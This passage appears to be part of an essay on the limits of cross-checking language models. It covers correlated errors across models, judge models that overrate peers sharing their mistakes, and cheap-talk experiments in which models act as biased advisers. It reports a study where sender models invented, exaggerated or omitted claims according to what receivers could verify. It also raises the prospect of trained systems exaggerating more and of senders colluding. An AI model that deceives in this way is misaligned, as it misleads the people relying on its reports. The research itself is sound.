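Adding more models may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them, but the vote gave no way to tell which model was right.

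*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar problem in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors average zero, averaging their forecasts cuts the mean squared error by 15% at a correlation of 0.77 and by 53% at a correlation of 0.2. At 0.77, adding more forecasters could not cut the error by more than 23%.

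Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. The effect was stronger for models from the same company.

In the theory of cheap talk, comparing reports can expose a lie because both experts know the true state. If both misread it in the same way, their honest reports will match, and the decision-maker will have no sign of the error.

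### Language models as biased advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in Crawford and Sobel's game. A model saw its bias, the payoff rule and a number between 0 and 1, and then sent one message. The study covered eight models and 39,569 messages.

In theory, a biased expert can credibly reveal only which interval the state lies in. The models instead reported almost exactly the state plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The table compares how much the messages revealed with how much they would reveal in the most informative equilibrium, on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for full revelation. It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often.

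| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

This resembles how people over-communicate in laboratory experiments. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, the models designed for step-by-step reasoning named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others almost never did. So the reasoning models could work out the strategic answer but did not use it unprompted.

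A user who knows such an adviser's bias can subtract it from the report and needs no second opinion. If she doesn't know the bias, a second adviser may not help. Suppose the state is 0.40 and two advisers with biases of 0.08 and −0.08 report 0.48 and 0.32. Their reports would be the same if the state were 0.32 and the first adviser had a bias of 0.16 while the second had none. If the state were 0.40 and both had a bias of 0.08, they would both report 0.48, and she might take their agreement as confirmation.

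This transparency may not last. The models got their biases from a prompt and sent single messages. If users routinely subtracted the bias, a system trained to increase its payoff would have an incentive to exaggerate more, as a human expert would.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings in which the sender and receiver are both language models. The receiver can pay to check some of the sender's claims, so the game mixes cheap talk with verifiable disclosure. Among five models, those that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers. Senders switched between inventing, exaggerating and omitting information depending on what the receiver could check. Giving receivers a summary of successful strategies from earlier games made them harder to mislead.

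Both studies use one sender at a time, so neither tests whether language models would report honestly when checked against one another. A test of the simultaneous-report models would also have to prevent the senders from communicating.
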